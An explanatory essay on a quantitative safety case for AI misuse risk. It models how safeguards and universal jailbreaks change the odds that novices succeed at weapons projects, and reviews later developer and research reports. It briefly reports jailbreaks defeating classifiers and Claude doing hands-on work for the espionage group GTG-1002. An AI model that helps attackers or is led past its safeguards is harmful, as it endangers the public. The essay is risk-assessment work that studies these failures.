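| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also increases the damage or keeps people motivated | Too low |
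| People make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They ask only for what is easy to get and find the rest elsewhere | Too low |
| People make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more | They save up questions for a day when a jailbreak works | Too low |

The expected number of successes is correct even if attempts are not independent, as long as each person's probability of success accounts for the chance that someone else shares a jailbreak. In the example, suppose that in one year out of ten a public jailbreak removes the four months of evasion time for everybody. The expected number of successes would rise from 0.15 to about 0.16 a year. It could not exceed 0.29 a year, the expected number without safeguards, unless the jailbreak also attracted more people.

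Sharing a jailbreak matters more in two other ways. Before release, the red team can't measure the effect of a jailbreak nobody has found yet, so the estimated probabilities may be too low. The formula also multiplies every success by the same *D*, but several attacks in one year could do more damage together than separately.

The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed is harder to defend. If the assistant led twice as many people to try, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.15 to 0.30, which would cancel out the benefit of the safeguards. Righetti's scenario included such a doubling for people with less training. The formula as written uses the same *a* with and without the assistant, but a developer can allow for the increase by using a higher *a* for the case with the assistant.

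The assumption about time has a similar problem. It allows the assistant to improve someone's chance of success within a given period, because p_pre can be higher than p_none, but it doesn't allow the assistant to change how long people persist. If ten of the 90 people in the six-month group saw enough progress to continue for two years, the expected number of successes would again be 0.30. Repeated refusals might instead make people give up sooner, in which case the estimate would be too high.

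*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separately measures three ways AI could affect computer crime: attacks could succeed more often, become more numerous, or target victims who are more valuable or better defended. A model based only on time would mostly capture the change in success rate. Claude did most of the hands-on work for the espionage group GTG-1002, which may have let the group launch more attacks.

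Testers may choose the easiest requests on the list, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times. The test therefore has a safety margin, because it makes the safeguards look weaker than they would be against someone who needs the hard answers too. That margin may not fully make up for attackers who use the assistant for the easy parts and a textbook or another company's model for the rest.

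### Three months to respond

More people can search for jailbreaks after release than before, so the developer in the safety case commits to three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below *T*. It keeps testing after release, with a red team that also searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks. If it predicts from these tests that the risk will exceed *T*, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

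Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments, in which novices start their attempts at random times, to find out whether responding within a month is fast enough. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless for everyone. The risk then rises quickly and eventually levels off at a higher level. In their published example, the risk passed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response would have been in time.

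The delay occurs because one day of unrestricted access isn't enough to complete a project that takes months. In the example with 1,000 attempts, a person who has spent 12 months and lost four to safeguards has made eight months of progress, which gives a 0.3% chance of success. A month with the jailbreak raises this to 0.4%, and three months raise it to 0.6%. When harm takes months to carry out, the developer therefore has more time to respond than in the earlier calculation of repair times, where it needed to act within days.

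However, the three months come from example parameters, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month limit as arbitrary. The delay depends partly on how far below the threshold *T* the risk was at the start. If the safeguards had kept the risk only just below *T*, it might pass *T* within days. The developer also has to notice the jailbreak. If it then needs a month to respond, a group that keeps its method secret for more than two months would leave the developer too little time.

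The simulation also assumes the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts, although news of a working method could bring back people who had given up. The printed outline of the program appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak, which would exaggerate the later risk, but the program that produced the published curve may not contain this mistake.

Clymer and colleagues warn that this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. Grok's image edits are an extreme example of both. One request was enough to cause harm, and a developer that took a month to respond would have acted after most of the harm was done.

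### How far to trust the number

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally more useful than no model. An error in *a* or *D* changes the result by the same factor, so if experts' estimates of each vary by a factor of ten, the expected harm varies by a factor of 100. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic with the imagined AI was almost as wide.

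Cautious estimates also have a drawback. A developer who doubled each of five quantities that are multiplied together would get a result 32 times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations of this kind would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

The model is more reliable for comparing safeguards than for estimating absolute risk. The safeguards in the example reduce expected successes by 48% whether there are 10 or 1,000 attempts a year, and regardless of the damage each success causes. A developer could therefore use the model to choose between a better classifier and stricter identity checks, even if nobody knows *a* to within a factor of ten. But to show that the risk is below *T*, the developer needs the absolute figure.

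The success curve is also hard to measure. Anthropic ran a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It reported average scores of 25% for those who had only the internet and 63% for those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, but every participant's plan contained critical failures. The scores rate the plans, not the chance of making a weapon, and the trial doesn't show how that chance would grow over six months or two years of work.

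### What developers and researchers have done since

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible path for developers to adapt. Anthropic's February report addresses much of the same material for chemical and biological weapons. It considers people with limited resources, assumes that a non-expert would need months of work and dozens of queries, and treats universal jailbreaks as the main way around the safeguards. But it rates the contribution of Anthropic's models to catastrophic risk in words, as "very low but not negligible", rather than multiplying attempts, success rates and damage.

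A verbal rating may be a fair way to describe such uncertain evidence, but it can't be compared with a numerical threshold, and outsiders can't tell which estimate would have to change for the rating to rise. A wide numerical range, given with the estimates used to calculate it, would be more informative.

The report does repeat one number that such a model could use. Anthropic had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. As of February 2026, it knew of no such jailbreak since it introduced upgraded classifiers in May 2025. It had learned of others privately through its bounty programme and outside testers, and these took longer to fix than it had hoped.

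The protection at the predicted limit depends on whether people can save up their questions. If a person could make progress on only one day in five, they would get less than five months' worth of progress in two years, and their chance of success in the example with 1,000 attempts would be below 0.1%. If they could ask everything in one day and then work from the answers, their chance would be close to the full 2%. Dozens of queries fit easily into a day, but a novice may not know what to ask until something goes wrong in the laboratory. Anthropic expects long-term help to matter far more than a single session, but admits it can't be confident about this.

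Anthropic's August 2026 report comes closer to a formula, but for the risk that its models act against people's wishes, not for misuse. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report breaks expected harm into the probability that a problem occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. He accepts this breakdown as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the parts.

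Researchers outside the large developers have made more use of yearly figures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calculates expected annual economic damage for a set of attack scenarios, using experts' judgements to link a model's test scores to the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites Clymer and colleagues' safety case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits for misuse should be based on expected harm, as *T* is, but concludes that there is too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

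A real case has also tested the claim that safeguards stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support this claim mainly with the developer's own commitments and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards. But the developer's own actions can also leave safeguards missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers did not run on these conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added risk may have been slight. In the model's terms, though, their evasion time was only the time needed to get past the remaining safeguards, such as refusal training. February's rating of "very low" also dates from the period when the filters were off.
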